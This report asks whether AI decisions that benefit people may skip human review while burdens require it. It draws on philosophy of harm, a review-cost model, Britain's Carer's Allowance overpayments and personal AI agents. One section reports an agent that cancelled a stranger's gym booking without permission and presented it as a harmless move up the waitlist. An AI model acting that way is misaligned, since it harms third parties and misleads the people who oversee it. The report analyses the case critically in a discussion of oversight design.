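# Should an AI's freedom to act depend on whether its action benefits or burdens the people affected?

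## What does the rule say, and what would it have an AI do?

Organisations that let software make decisions have to settle which ones a human should check first. One option, which this report calls the benefit-burden rule, is to let an AI act without review when the outcome favours the person affected and require human review when it does not. A few areas of government and business already use this rule. Several US states let a health insurer's AI approve medical care on its own but not refuse it, and Finnish customs may automate a favourable answer to a request for review but not an adverse one.

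Whether the same rule could govern AI systems that act unasked is a newer question, and by late 2026 such systems are consumer products. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. In early December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026); before that, only more expensive plans included them. A Dot keeps working after its user has closed the chat and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). But a sensitive action can also benefit the user. An agent that rebooks its user on a cheaper train has spent money and probably done the user a favour. Users who tire of approving favours will want the agent to act without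 asking, and the benefit-burden rule would allow that.

### Who is affected, what is favourable, and when the review comes

An affected person is anyone whose interests the action changes, whether or not that person uses or instructs the AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has a similarly broad definition of an "AI subject" as any person, group or organisation affected by the use of an AI system. It contrasts the AI subject with the "AI actor" that provides or deploys the system. In one of its cases, a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, though none of the outlets had applied for anything or given the system an instruction.

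*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the oversight of autonomous systems, uses "beneficiaries" for the people whose interests the system should serve and "principal" for the person or institution with authority to set its goal. In a housing office, the applicant is the beneficiary and the office is the principal. With a personal agent, the user is usually both. Anyone else whose interests the action affects is a third party.

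Leaving third parties out would make the rule much easier to apply, but it would permit some of the worst things people do with AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. It recorded malicious use in 198 of them, such as a scam built on a faked video, where the user gets what they want and someone else is harmed. A deepfake scandal is more likely to reach a public database than a presumptuous email is, so the study is weak evidence about how often ordinary errands hurt outsiders. It also covers only generative AI. An earlier analysis it discusses, of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, found mostly harm to the person using the system.

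A favourable decision gives the person what they asked for, or improves their legal or practical position. An adverse decision refuses, reduces, delays or takes away something, or imposes a duty. Both definitions need a baseline, a situation to compare the outcome with. If a landlord announces a 5 per cent rent increase and then settles for 3, the tenant is better off than under the announced increase but worse off than last month.

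Someone also has to classify actions as benefits or burdens. A legislature or an office can write a list in advance, the affected person can judge, or the AI can decide case by case. Whoever classifies an action also decides whether anyone reviews it, so an AI that classifies its own action can exempt it from review by calling it a benefit.

The rule concerns prior review, in which a human with power to change a decision checks it before it takes effect. If an AI grants something alone, its decision may still be reviewed later through an appeal, complaint or audit. Law on automated decisions often relies on later review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies on solely automated decisions, 12 of which give people an explicit right to human intervention, typically after the decision is made. People who got what they asked for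 have little reason to use this right, so it probably already works as a check on adverse decisions. The benefit-burden rule requires that check before the decision takes effect, and so also protects people who would never have complained.

### Sorting by type of decision or by forecast

An office can judge whether an outcome is favourable in two ways. In the decision-type version, it looks only at the type of decision, so a grant goes through without human review and a refusal goes to a person, and nobody asks what happens to the applicant afterwards. In the forecast version, the AI predicts whether its action will leave people better off than they would otherwise be, and acts alone only when the forecast is good. The two versions can give different results for the same case.

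The decision-type version suits an office that handles applications because the office already has the information needed to apply it. Applicants state what they want, the scheme's rules list the possible outcomes, and each decision has an addressee. An auditor can check compliance by looking for refusals without a reviewer's name. The AI doesn't have to judge anyone's welfare. It may be wrong about whether an applicant qualifies, but the rule allows any grant, including a mistaken one.

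A personal agent's tasks don't divide into grants and refusals. OpenAI measures its agents on errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, as Forlini notes. An email asking the landlord for a lower rent might save the user money or damage the relationship. One could write a list of action types for agents too, and requiring approval before sensitive actions is a step toward that, but the same type of action can benefit or burden the people affected. A purchase, for example, can be a bargain or a mistake. To tell which, the agent has to predict consequences, so a general-purpose agent needs the forecast version of the rule.

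To state that version more exactly, let W(*i*, *a*) be how well off person *i* ends up if the AI takes action *a*, and let *b* be a baseline. The AI may act unreviewed only if the expected value of W(*i*, *a*) is at least as high as that of W(*i*, *b*) for every affected person, and higher for the beneficiary. Read literally, this rules out almost every unreviewed action. A housing grant leaves less money for the next applicant, and even a friendly email takes a minute of its reader's time. If the AI may instead add up gains and losses across people, one person's benefit can outweigh another's burden, and the rule no longer protects the person who bears it. A threshold below which losses to third parties do not count seems unavoidable, and someone has to set it. The decision-type version avoids the problem, rather bluntly, by counting only effects on the addressee.

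### One application, four outcomes

Suppose an applicant asks a city's housing office for €6,000 to cover the deposit and first month's rent on a flat. The landlord will hold the flat for three weeks. The office's AI can grant the full amount, grant €4,000, refuse the request, or ask for more payslips.

Under a rule based on the type of decision, the full grant goes out at once and the refusal goes to a caseworker. Few people would dispute either classification. The €4,000 grant is harder to classify because it gives the applicant money but refuses €2,000 of the €6,000 she asked for, so it meets the definitions of both a favourable and an adverse decision. The office could treat anything short of the full request as adverse. That is safe, but a caseworker would then have to review the case of every applicant who asks for too much. Or the office could pay the €4,000 now and have a person decide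 on the other €2,000. Splitting the decision looks better, provided that the applicant can take the money without losing her claim to the rest.

The request for payslips delays the money and gives the applicant a task, so on a strict reading it is adverse, even though it doesn't settle the application. Sending every such letter through a caseworker would take up most of the caseworkers' time. But if the AI can send them all on its own, it could in effect turn people down without a formal refusal, because some will give up or miss the landlord's deadline. A workable compromise might let the AI ask once, for documents the scheme already lists, and send any further request to a person.

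Suppose instead that the AI forecasts what will happen if the office asks for payslips. The file is thin enough that the office could reasonably grant or refuse the application, payslips lead to a full grant in 70 per cent of such cases, and the delay carries a 20 per cent risk that the applicant loses the flat. If those two chances are independent, asking for payslips gives her a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent chance of getting the money in time. That is far better than a refusal and clearly worse than an immediate grant, so whether the letter is a benefit depends on which of these is the baseline, and the office cannot settle that by forecasting better. The part grant has the same problem, because €4,000 is a gain compared with nothing but a loss compared with €6,000. If the scheme entitles her to the full sum, €6,000 is surely the fair comparison, but somebody must first work out what she is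 entitled to.

A forecast can reverse how the rule classifies even the two easy outcomes. If the AI predicts that the applicant will fall behind on the rent and end the year evicted and in debt, granting the application would count as a burden and go to review, while refusing it would count as a benefit and go out unreviewed. The rule would then let the AI refuse people for their own good, even though the office adopted it to protect them from automated refusals.

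The same application shows how the rule differs from other ways of choosing which decisions a human should review. A test by size of stakes would send the €6,000 decision to a person whether it was a grant or a refusal, and would let the AI issue a €50 refusal on its own. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties human involvement to the level of risk in roughly this way, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, its announcement of an earlier product, that ChatGPT would ask permission before "actions of consequence". A test by reversibility could reverse the benefit-burden rule, letting the AI refuse but not grant, since an office can undo a refusal on appeal but may struggle to recover money from a landlord. A test by the AI's confidence would let it issue a near-certain refusal but hold a doubtful grant for review.

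### A queue that may not reject anyone

A recent humanitarian aid project has adopted half of the rule. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model that scores households by need, predicts how a package of cash, vouchers or food would help each one, and assembles a plan within a budget. The system may build a queue for a human to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person also reviews every grant, so the project offers no support for letting an AI approve aid alone.

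Nowak argues, partly on historical grounds, that the ban on automatic rejection should be a hard constraint and not a preference. The examples include Jordan's Takaful cash programme, as well as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which authorities wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients and parents. Nowak also points to a scheme in Togo that chose households from mobile-phone data and missed 53 per cent of those it should have reached. Where a mistake can deprive someone of aid, Nowak argues, the technology should change slowly and a human who can explain the decision should have the final say. Nowak accepts that human oversight is not a guarantee, and cites research on how often it fails.

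The project's own simulation shows that a ban on rejection may cover little. In a run with a budget of $12 million, 272,508 households could not meet their basic needs, and the planner found a package for 109,650 of them. It did not reject the other 163,000 or so, but they were left without a plan. Only 384 of the 1,000 neediest households, ranked by score, got a package, because the planner looked for the most need it could close per dollar and larger families cost more to help. One household that ranked 281st, with a shortfall of 97 per cent of its basic monthly budget, got nothing, while another that ranked 221,544th, with a shortfall of under 6 per cent, got a small cash grant.

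Nowak acknowledges all this and says that the person who works through the queue needs to know what it ranks. The households are synthetic and nobody has yet trained the model on real people's judgements, so the figures describe the planner's logic, not an actual aid programme. But the same logic would apply to any fixed budget. When the money runs out, households low in the queue are in effect refused, and a reviewer who works from the top down may never reach them. A housing office that let its AI order the waiting list would face the same problem.

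For now the benefit-burden rule exists mainly as a collection of sector rules like these, each with its own list of decisions, and it is harder to find a defence of it as a general principle for AI. General proposals tend to start from something else, such as the level of risk. Li and colleagues, in their essay on autonomous systems, start from the outside information that a check requires, and add further checks before irreversible actions. Perhaps nobody had much use for a general version of the rule while AI systems mostly processed applications, because a list of outcomes was enough. A defence that included personal agents would have to cover forecasts of an action's effects as well as listed outcomes. It would also have to explain why a wrong refusal deserves a check beforehand when a wrong grant does not.

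## Why review burdens but not benefits?

A wrong refusal and a wrong grant are both mistakes, so an office that checks only its refusals has chosen to leave some mistakes uncorrected. It could defend that choice on moral grounds, since people generally need a better reason to burden someone than to benefit them. It could also cite fairness, the harm caused by delay, or the cost of review. These arguments overlap less than one might expect, and the moral one fits poorly with an AI that does people favours they didn't ask for.

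### Gold from the air

A detailed version of the moral argument comes from a debate over whether a child with a painful congenital condition may sue those who brought the child into existence, even if the child's life is worth living. The philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin asked this question in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, had compared the defendants in such cases to a rescuer who breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling her out of the water. Feinberg thought the rescuer owes nothing for the arm, because an injury caused in saving someone's life is not really a harm.

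Shiffrin agreed that the rescuer owes nothing but disagreed about why. She counted pain, injury, disability and death as harms whatever else comes with them, so the broken arm is a harm. The rescuer may break the arm because doing so prevents a worse harm. Shiffrin denied that anyone may do the same to provide a "pure benefit", an improvement that does not consist in preventing or removing a harm. A surgeon may not break an unconsenting patient's arm to give the patient an exceptional memory or twenty extra IQ points.

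Her main illustration, as Singh retells it in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, is about a rich man called Wealthy who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island. They don't need the money. He can deliver it only by plane, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one, Unlucky, gets a broken arm. Unlucky may well be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand compensation, because Wealthy put him at risk without asking and was not saving him from anything worse.

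The argument supports caution about burdens, but not about every adverse decision. If an office stops paying the rent of a family with nowhere else to go, Shiffrin would count that as causing harm. Refusing help to someone already sleeping in a car leaves a harm in place, and in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Shiffrin gives preventing and relieving harm, as well as avoiding it, priority over comparable benefits. Refusing a well-paid commuter a bicycle subsidy only withholds a pure benefit. She even holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm, which Rabenberg finds strange in *Harm* (2015). Her argument would therefore justify reviewing some refusals but not others, while the benefit-burden rule requires review of them all.

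It would also permit some burdens that the rule delays. When a bank's AI freezes a customer's card during a theft, it imposes a small harm to prevent a larger one, much as the rescuer does. Under the rule, the freeze is an adverse decision, so it must wait for a person to review it, and the money may be gone by then.

Unasked favours are harder to exempt from review. Suppose a personal agent moves its user's savings into an account that pays more interest but locks the money up for a year. Most users gain, but one needs the money in March for a deposit and loses a flat. The agent has done roughly what Wealthy did in the gold case, exposing its user to a risk without asking, for the sake of a pure benefit. The forecast version of the benefit-burden rule would allow this, because the user's expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Shiffrin objects to offsetting harms against benefits in this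 way when the person has not consented. Someone who applies for a housing grant has at least asked for the money, so the gold case is no reason to hold up grants. But it does count against extending the exemption from offices that answer requests to agents that act on their own initiative.

In the notes to her 2012 article, Shiffrin describes a weaker version of her strict principle. Under this version, causing harm to confer a benefit might be permissible if the benefit is large enough, or if the benefactor has a good motive and accepts liability for any harm that results. A company could adopt something like this by letting its agent do mildly risky favours and promising to compensate people when they go wrong. Replacing prior review with compensation seems fair when the harm is a bad ticket or a bank charge, but not when someone loses their home.

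### Harm, risk or missing permission?

Critics explain what Wealthy did wrong in several ways, which lead to different rules for an AI. One explanation is that he might have killed someone. MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law lecture notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, point out that most people would not want to risk death for a gold brick, and that imposing that risk on others is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Without the danger of death, the case is less clear. If Wealthy's wrong was recklessness, the gold case has little bearing on an agent whose worst mistake costs its user €50.

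Another explanation is that a drowning person would obviously agree to a broken arm in order to be rescued, while an islander might not agree to falling gold. On this view, an AI could act without asking whenever it could predict consent. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Shiffrin had two answers. She thought that harming someone to benefit them is harder to justify than harming them to prevent something worse, even when consent is equally likely. She also suggested that consent to benefits is harder to predict, because the value of a benefit is more personal. For software, the second answer seems stronger. An agent can safely assume that its user doesn't want to be robbed, but some users would want a cheaper train that leaves at five in the morning and others wouldn't.

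Singh tests the appeal to predicted consent with the example of parents who make a teenager stay in and study in the hope of a place at a good college. The parents seem to impose a burden for a benefit, yet few people object. Singh replies that presumed consent can justify harming someone to avert a greater harm but not to confer a pure benefit. He adds that the size of the burden matters a great deal, and a dull evening indoors is a much smaller burden than a broken arm. On this view, small burdens may be tolerable without consent, and a general-purpose agent would need some such allowance to do anything.

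Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, doubts that the weight of harm explains why we need permission. We normally need permission to injure someone for their own good, but we don't need it to give them money. However, we also need permission to give someone a back massage, even a pleasant and painless one. Since the massage does no harm, the duty to ask may rest on a person's right over their own body.

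Bradley goes further and argues that there is no coherent way to give harm general priority over benefit. If every harm outranked every benefit, preventing a slightly painful scratch would matter more than a great advance in human knowledge. If harms and benefits instead lie on one scale and harms merely count for more, a patient might have to refuse a treatment that would leave her better off. For example, if a treatment brings her 10 units of good and 9 of bad, and the bad counts one and a half times, the bad weighs 13.5 and outweighs the good. If harms and benefits share no scale, nobody can say which harm equals which benefit, so it makes no sense to claim that a harm outweighs an equal benefit.

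The argument about the scale is awkward for anyone who applies the asymmetry to their own choices, but Shiffrin's main claim is about choosing for others. She allows that people may reasonably accept a harm to themselves for a benefit they want. She also concedes that the idea of equal harms and benefits is obscure, and says that rough comparisons will do. A housing office has only rough comparisons to work with anyway, and its caseworkers can see that losing a home is worse than missing a bicycle subsidy without measuring either.

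If Bradley is right about permission, an agent should ask before it touches what belongs to someone, such as a bank account or private letters, whether or not it expects to help. People's rights over what belongs to them give no general reason to review refusals, but they might give one where the law entitles people to a payment. A wrong refusal denies the applicant something that is hers, while a wrong grant takes nothing from her. So the benefit-burden rule would be easier to defend for entitlements than for discretionary grants.

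Harman takes a middle position in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004). She agrees with Shiffrin that preventing a worse harm justifies causing harm much more easily than providing benefits does, but she thinks benefits are sometimes enough. Ordinary parents expose a child to the injuries and illnesses of any human life, and in her view the good things in that life outweigh the reasons against having the child. However, benefits do not excuse a harm when the person causing it could have provided similar benefits without it. Wealthy could deliver his gift only by plane, but an agent that wants to move its user's savings can send a message first, so the user can get the higher interest without a risk they didn't choose. Asking about every favour would take up too much of the user's attention and defeat the purpose, but locking up someone's savings for a year is important enough to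 ask about.

Harman also distinguishes two senses in which benefits can "outweigh" harms. They can be greater than the harms, or they can make it permissible to cause the harms. She imagines a man whose time in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding of life so much that his life went better overall than it would have otherwise. His gains exceed his suffering, but they do nothing to make the imprisonment permissible. An AI that only predicted whether people would end up better off would miss this difference.

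A related difficulty is that an action can benefit someone by luck. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, McMahan adapts an example from Feinberg in which a careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's arm. She misses her flight, and the plane crashes on take-off, killing everyone on board. The driver's carelessness saved her life, yet McMahan thinks he owes her damages just as he would if the plane had landed safely. If the driver had known the plane would crash and had no other way to keep her off it, crashing the taxi would have been permissible and perhaps obligatory. This suggests judging an AI's action by what the system had reason to expect, since an accidental benefit is no evidence that the AI should have been free to act.

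Attending only to harm can also make an agent too timid. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell, 2026) discusses theories on which, in certain contexts, only harmful actions are impermissible. These theories risk requiring people to avoid creating a good life because it could have been better. An agent designed on similar lines might drop a useful but imperfect favour because nobody would have grounds for complaint if it did nothing.

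### Being heard and being kept waiting

Fair procedure gives a reason to review burdens but not benefits, even if harms don't weigh more than benefits. Someone who gets everything she asked for has nothing to contest, but someone who is about to lose something has a claim to be heard before the decision takes effect. Many statutes recognize this claim by requiring hearings and reasons. The person facing the loss may know something the file doesn't show, for instance that her payslips are missing because her employer went bankrupt. Even if nothing she says would change the outcome, hearing her treats her as a person to whom the office owes an explanation.

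Strictly, this argument requires more than the benefit-burden rule provides. A caseworker can review and confirm a refusal by reading the same file as the AI, without hearing from the applicant. To satisfy the applicant's claim, the office would have to tell her what it intends to do and let her reply before the caseworker decides. Her reply would probably improve the review too, since the caseworker would then know something the AI did not.

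The claim is strongest for people who would lose something they already have. A tenant who has received a monthly payment for two years has planned around it in a way that a new applicant has not. The benefit-burden rule treats stopping the payment and refusing the application alike, which is simple and errs in the applicant's favour.

When a decision is favourable, only the person who requested it has "nothing to contest". If a city lets a bar stay open until three in the morning, the owner is satisfied, but the people who live upstairs have reason to object. The claim also fails for favours that nobody requested. An agent that rebooks a user onto an earlier train without being asked has not granted her a request, and she may have had a good reason for taking the later one. So the argument from fair procedure, like Shiffrin's, supports exempting requested benefits much more strongly than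 unrequested ones.

A more practical reason not to review grants is that review takes time. In the housing case, the landlord will hold the flat for three weeks, so if a caseworker takes four weeks to confirm a correct grant, the applicant loses the flat anyway. Delaying a correct refusal does less harm, although the applicant would still want to know early enough to try elsewhere.

Reviewing grants also slows down the review of refusals. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month. Its AI would grant 800 and refuse 200, and its caseworkers can review 250. If they have to review every decision, the backlog grows by 750 cases a month, and people the AI wrongly refused wait in the same queue as people it was right to pay. If they review only refusals, they keep up and have time for 50 more reviews a month.

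All this assumes that most of the grants are correct. Issuing a wrong grant quickly does not help the public budget, and how much that matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its mistakes cost.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple model puts these quantities together. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong and *L* the total loss from a wrong decision, to everybody and not just to the applicant. Let *r* be the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches and puts right, and *c* the cost of a review, including the cost of delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, plus *c*. The review is worth having when the second figure is lower, which is to say when

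*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The figures below are illustrative, in euros, and do not come from any real office.

| Decision | *r* | *p* | *L* | *r* × *p* × *L* | *c* | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 350 | 40 | Yes |
| Approval | 0.7 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 14 | 40 | No |
| Approval with a costlier error | 0.7 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 140 | 40 | Yes |
| Refusal with a weak reviewer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 25 | 40 | No |

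With the figures in the top two rows, the benefit-burden rule is good management. Reviewing a refusal costs €40 and prevents €350 of expected loss, while reviewing an approval costs the same and prevents only €14. But this result depends on the figures, not on the labels "refusal" and "approval". If a wrong approval costs €10,000 instead of €1,000, reviewing approvals also saves money; the break-even point is about €2,860. And if reviewers catch only 5 per cent of wrong refusals, reviewing refusals loses money, because they need to catch at least 8 per cent to cover the cost.

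The rule is good policy on cost alone only if *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c* for most adverse decisions and less than *c* for most favourable ones. This is more likely if the AI gets refusals wrong more often than grants, but it may not. Designers can make an AI stricter or more generous, and a more generous one will make more wrong grants and fewer wrong refusals. An office that pays €40 to review each refusal and nothing for a grant has a reason to prefer a generous AI, so adopting the rule could itself raise *p* for grants.

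The rule also assumes that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant. That is plausible for a rental deposit, where a wrong refusal can leave someone homeless and a wrong grant wastes a limited sum of public money. It is implausible for a firearms licence. The model can include Shiffrin's argument by giving more weight to a euro lost by someone in serious need than to a euro overpaid from a large budget. The argument gives no such reason to raise *L* for small refusals to people who are comfortably off.

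The assumption about *r* may be the shakiest, since the research Nowak cites shows how often human oversight fails. Cost and fairness also conflict when *r* is low. On cost alone, an office whose reviewers catch 5 per cent of wrong refusals should stop reviewing refusals. But an applicant still has a claim to be heard even if the reviewers are bad at their job, so in fairness the office should improve the review, perhaps by giving the reviewer the applicant's reply.

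The model also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. Suppose a reviewer wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the AI's correct grants, and each reversal costs €5,000, like any other wrong refusal. With 98 per cent of grants correct, these reversals add 0.02 × 0.98 × 5,000 = €98 to the cost of reviewing a grant. Even when a wrong approval costs €10,000, review then prevents €140 of loss at a cost of €138, so a reviewer who is slightly too suspicious can cancel nearly all the benefit of checking grants.

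### Mistakes that nobody reports

An office that wants to use the model has to know *p*, but it will learn much more about its refusals than about its grants. People can appeal a refusal they think is wrong, while those who receive money by mistake rarely report it and may not know there was a mistake.

The imaginary office with 1,000 applications a month shows how misleading this can be. At the error rates in the table, it makes 240 wrong refusals and 192 wrong grants a year. Suppose it has no prior review, half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal successfully, and one in fifty of those wrongly granted reports the mistake. The office then learns of 120 wrong refusals and about four wrong grants. In its records, wrong refusals appear about thirty times as common as wrong grants, when the real ratio is five to four.

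Prior review of refusals widens the gap between what the office knows about wrong refusals and what it knows about wrong grants. Each time a caseworker corrects a refusal, the office learns something about how its AI goes wrong and can use the correction to improve the system. Unreviewed grants produce no corrections. If applicants discover which answers get a claim approved and pass them on, the share of wrong grants could rise from 2 to 10 per cent without the office noticing. At that rate, reviewing an approval where an error would lose €1,000 would prevent 0.7 × 0.10 × 1,000 = €70 of expected loss for €40, so the original reason for not reviewing approvals would no longer hold. Unless someone checks a sample of grants, the office will keep using the 2 per cent figure.

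Appeals can also miss wrong refusals, since people who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights may not appeal. And in some fields, wrong approvals are easier to detect than wrong refusals. A bank learns about its bad loans when borrowers stop paying, but it usually cannot find out which of the people it turned away would have repaid. Rejected borrowers can complain, but they cannot prove that they would have repaid. A lender that relied on feedback alone would therefore worry about its approvals and assume its refusals were correct.

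Personal agents may get little feedback on their mistakes. When an agent buys a cheap ticket, the user doesn't see the better one it passed over. A landlord who resents an agent's email about the rent has no formal way to appeal, and the user may not learn that the email harmed the relationship until the lease comes up for renewal.

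## How can an action that looks like a benefit burden someone?

An action that looks favourable can carry a hidden burden, meaning one that doesn't show in the decision itself. For example, an agent's email about the rent may make a landlord resentful. The benefit-burden rule can miss these burdens because it lets decisions that look good skip review. This counts against the rule only where a reviewer would have caught the burden. If a caseworker looking at the file would have approved the same decision, reviewing it would have taken time without protecting anyone.

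An action that looks like a benefit can hide a burden in at least six ways. A check before the decision would reliably have exposed only two of them: harm to a third party and the refusal of part of a request.

### An award that turns into a debt

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week to carers who earned no more than £151 a week after deductions. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) explains that there is no taper, so a carer who earns more than the limit loses the whole week's allowance. Someone who earned £1 too much every week for a year would gain £52 in wages and owe about £4,259.

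The Department for Work and Pensions keeps paying until it learns that a carer's circumstances have changed, which lets small breaches grow into large debts. In 2023–24 it identified nearly 60,000 new overpayments, about one for every fifteen people it was paying. They averaged £988, roughly 13 weeks' allowance, and 339 exceeded £10,000. The department also imposed more than 30,000 penalties of £50 on carers it considered negligent. At the end of the year, 136,730 people owed it a total of £251.7 million. The US Social Security Administration has the same problem on a larger scale, with about $23 billion in uncollected overpayments at the end of its 2023 fiscal year.

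Checking the awards beforehand would have helped little, because the trouble usually began later, when the carer's pay went up or the caring stopped. A reviewer would have found a correct decision and approved it. A perceptive reviewer might have noticed that an applicant worked irregular hours and would probably breach the limit one day, which would have been a good reason to warn her but not to refuse her the money.

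Reviewers would also have relied on department guidance that misstated the law on averaging irregular earnings. The guidance was wrong from April 2015 to September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). Disability policy expert Liz Sayce carried out that independent review, which the government published in November 2025. She blamed "systemic issues" for the overpayments and rejected the idea that carers had been widely at fault, according to Centre for Care's *The Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025).

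A check some weeks after the award would have worked better. The tax authority already alerts the department when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit. But in 2022–23 staff investigated only 47 per cent of the resulting cases, and the department's system deletes any case left uninvestigated for 187 days. The National Audit Office found that the department had set its staffing to meet a savings target, which it could do by investigating about half the alerts. The office also reports that in a 2024 pilot the department texted carers when an alert came in. It sent just over 3,500 messages and identified some 2,500 overpayments.

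The rule would send a demand for repayment to a human because it is an adverse decision. But by then the carer has spent the money, and a reviewer who followed the faulty guidance would have confirmed the wrong debt. In April 2026 the department began reassessing more than 200,000 cases, and it expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. It has continued to pursue carers in the meantime, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Benefits and Work, a welfare advice site. UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) records that the department received only 18 requests to waive Carer's Allowance debts in 2025–26 and granted three.

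A loan can also become a debt that the borrower cannot pay, but the duty to repay is in the contract from the start. A reviewer can therefore catch some bad loans before approval by comparing the repayments with the borrower's income, just as a doctor might catch an unnecessary operation before an insurer approves it. This makes the case for reviewing approvals stronger for credit than for welfare benefits.

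### The stranger on the waitlist

In April 2026 an Australian named Andrew asked an AI agent to book his gym classes, a job he found tedious. He used OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent its user can message on WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report. ABC News in Australia broke the story in August, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account.

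The agent first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place to test what the system would allow, and that Andrew was now third.

Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The gym's booking software checked for permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waitlist for another member, but not when someone cancelled another member's place. In effect, this reversed the benefit-burden rule by restricting the actions that could help a member and leaving the harmful one open to anyone. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and nobody seems to have told them. At Andrew's request, the agent drafted an email reporting the flaw to the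 software company, and he approved it before it was sent.

The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the booking before Andrew asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that it did so afterwards. If it was afterwards, Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to get, as the security researcher Florian Roth pointed out. The story also comes largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. Information Age reported that this made many readers suspicious. He has since deleted his blog post about the incident and turned down a BBC interview. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, published a notice about the case the day after ABC's report, but the notice relies on that report and offers no separate evidence (ASD, 2026).

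If the incident happened as described, a human check would have prevented it, provided the reviewer saw the action itself. Anyone who saw a request to cancel another member's booking would have refused it, presumably including Andrew, who tried to reverse the cancellation. But the agent presented the cancellation as a move from fourth place to third, and someone who saw only that would have taken it for a harmless favour. ASD advises people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where the agents may interact with other users. The chief executive of Arcade, a company that sells permission checks for agents, goes further and holds that whatever takes an action should never authorise it, The Next Web reports.

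Cancelling the first booking moved everyone behind it up a place, so at least three people gained and only one lost. An AI that added up gains and losses across people might have counted the cancellation as a benefit.

Better models may make incidents like this rarer. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do such things. When they don't, compensation may be a poor substitute for reviewing the action beforehand, because it is unclear who would pay. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that software cannot be liable but that the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer or even the operator of the faulty booking system might be.

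A proper decision can also leave a third party worse off. When a carer starts to receive Carer's Allowance, the person they look after usually stops getting a severe disability premium, an extra sum paid with their own benefits. This loss follows from published rules, so a reviewer or software with both people's files could predict it, and an office could add such awards to its list of decisions that need review.

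### Unwanted gifts and partial grants

Andrew's agent also gave him something he didn't want, at least not at a stranger's expense. In a far larger example from 2014, Apple added a new U2 album to the music libraries of some 500 million iTunes customers without asking them. The album was free, and many people were pleased, but others objected to finding music on their phones that they hadn't chosen. Within a week, Apple published a tool for removing it. About a month later, the company said 26 million people had downloaded the whole album, roughly 5 per cent of those who received it.

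Apple's gift had human review, since senior executives planned it, but they couldn't have known which customers wanted the album. A reviewer with one customer's account open would also have been guessing. An "add to library" button would have let each customer choose. To avoid giving people things they don't want, it usually makes more sense to ask them than to ask a reviewer.

The harm in Apple's case was trivial, but unrequested help can be dangerous. Suppose a housing office's AI notices that a woman qualifies for help with a deposit and writes to tell her. If she has a violent partner who opens the letter, he may conclude that she is planning to leave. A caseworker who didn't know about the partner would have sent the same letter.

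Someone who gets a partial grant, like the housing office's €4,000, doesn't get all of the benefit they wanted, but the office's records may show only a grant. Carer's Allowance is a more extreme case. According to the National Audit Office, 355,000 people in 2023–24 had claimed it and were entitled to it but received no payment, because they already had another benefit worth at least as much. Their entitlement could still qualify them for additions to other benefits, but a count of successful claims wouldn't distinguish them from carers who got the full amount.

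People can gain less than the amount they are awarded, even when the money arrives. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, falls by the full amount of any Carer's Allowance, but the carer gets an extra £198.31 a month. A carer on Universal Credit who is awarded £81.90 a week in Carer's Allowance is therefore about £46 a week better off.

Official summaries can hide partial refusals too. The government announced that it had "accepted, or partially accepted" 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations. Sayce had recommended treating debts caused by the system itself as not recoverable, and had made the case for both a quick, broad write-off and a slower review of individual cases. The government chose the slower review, which worries Centre for Care because the department is already short of staff.

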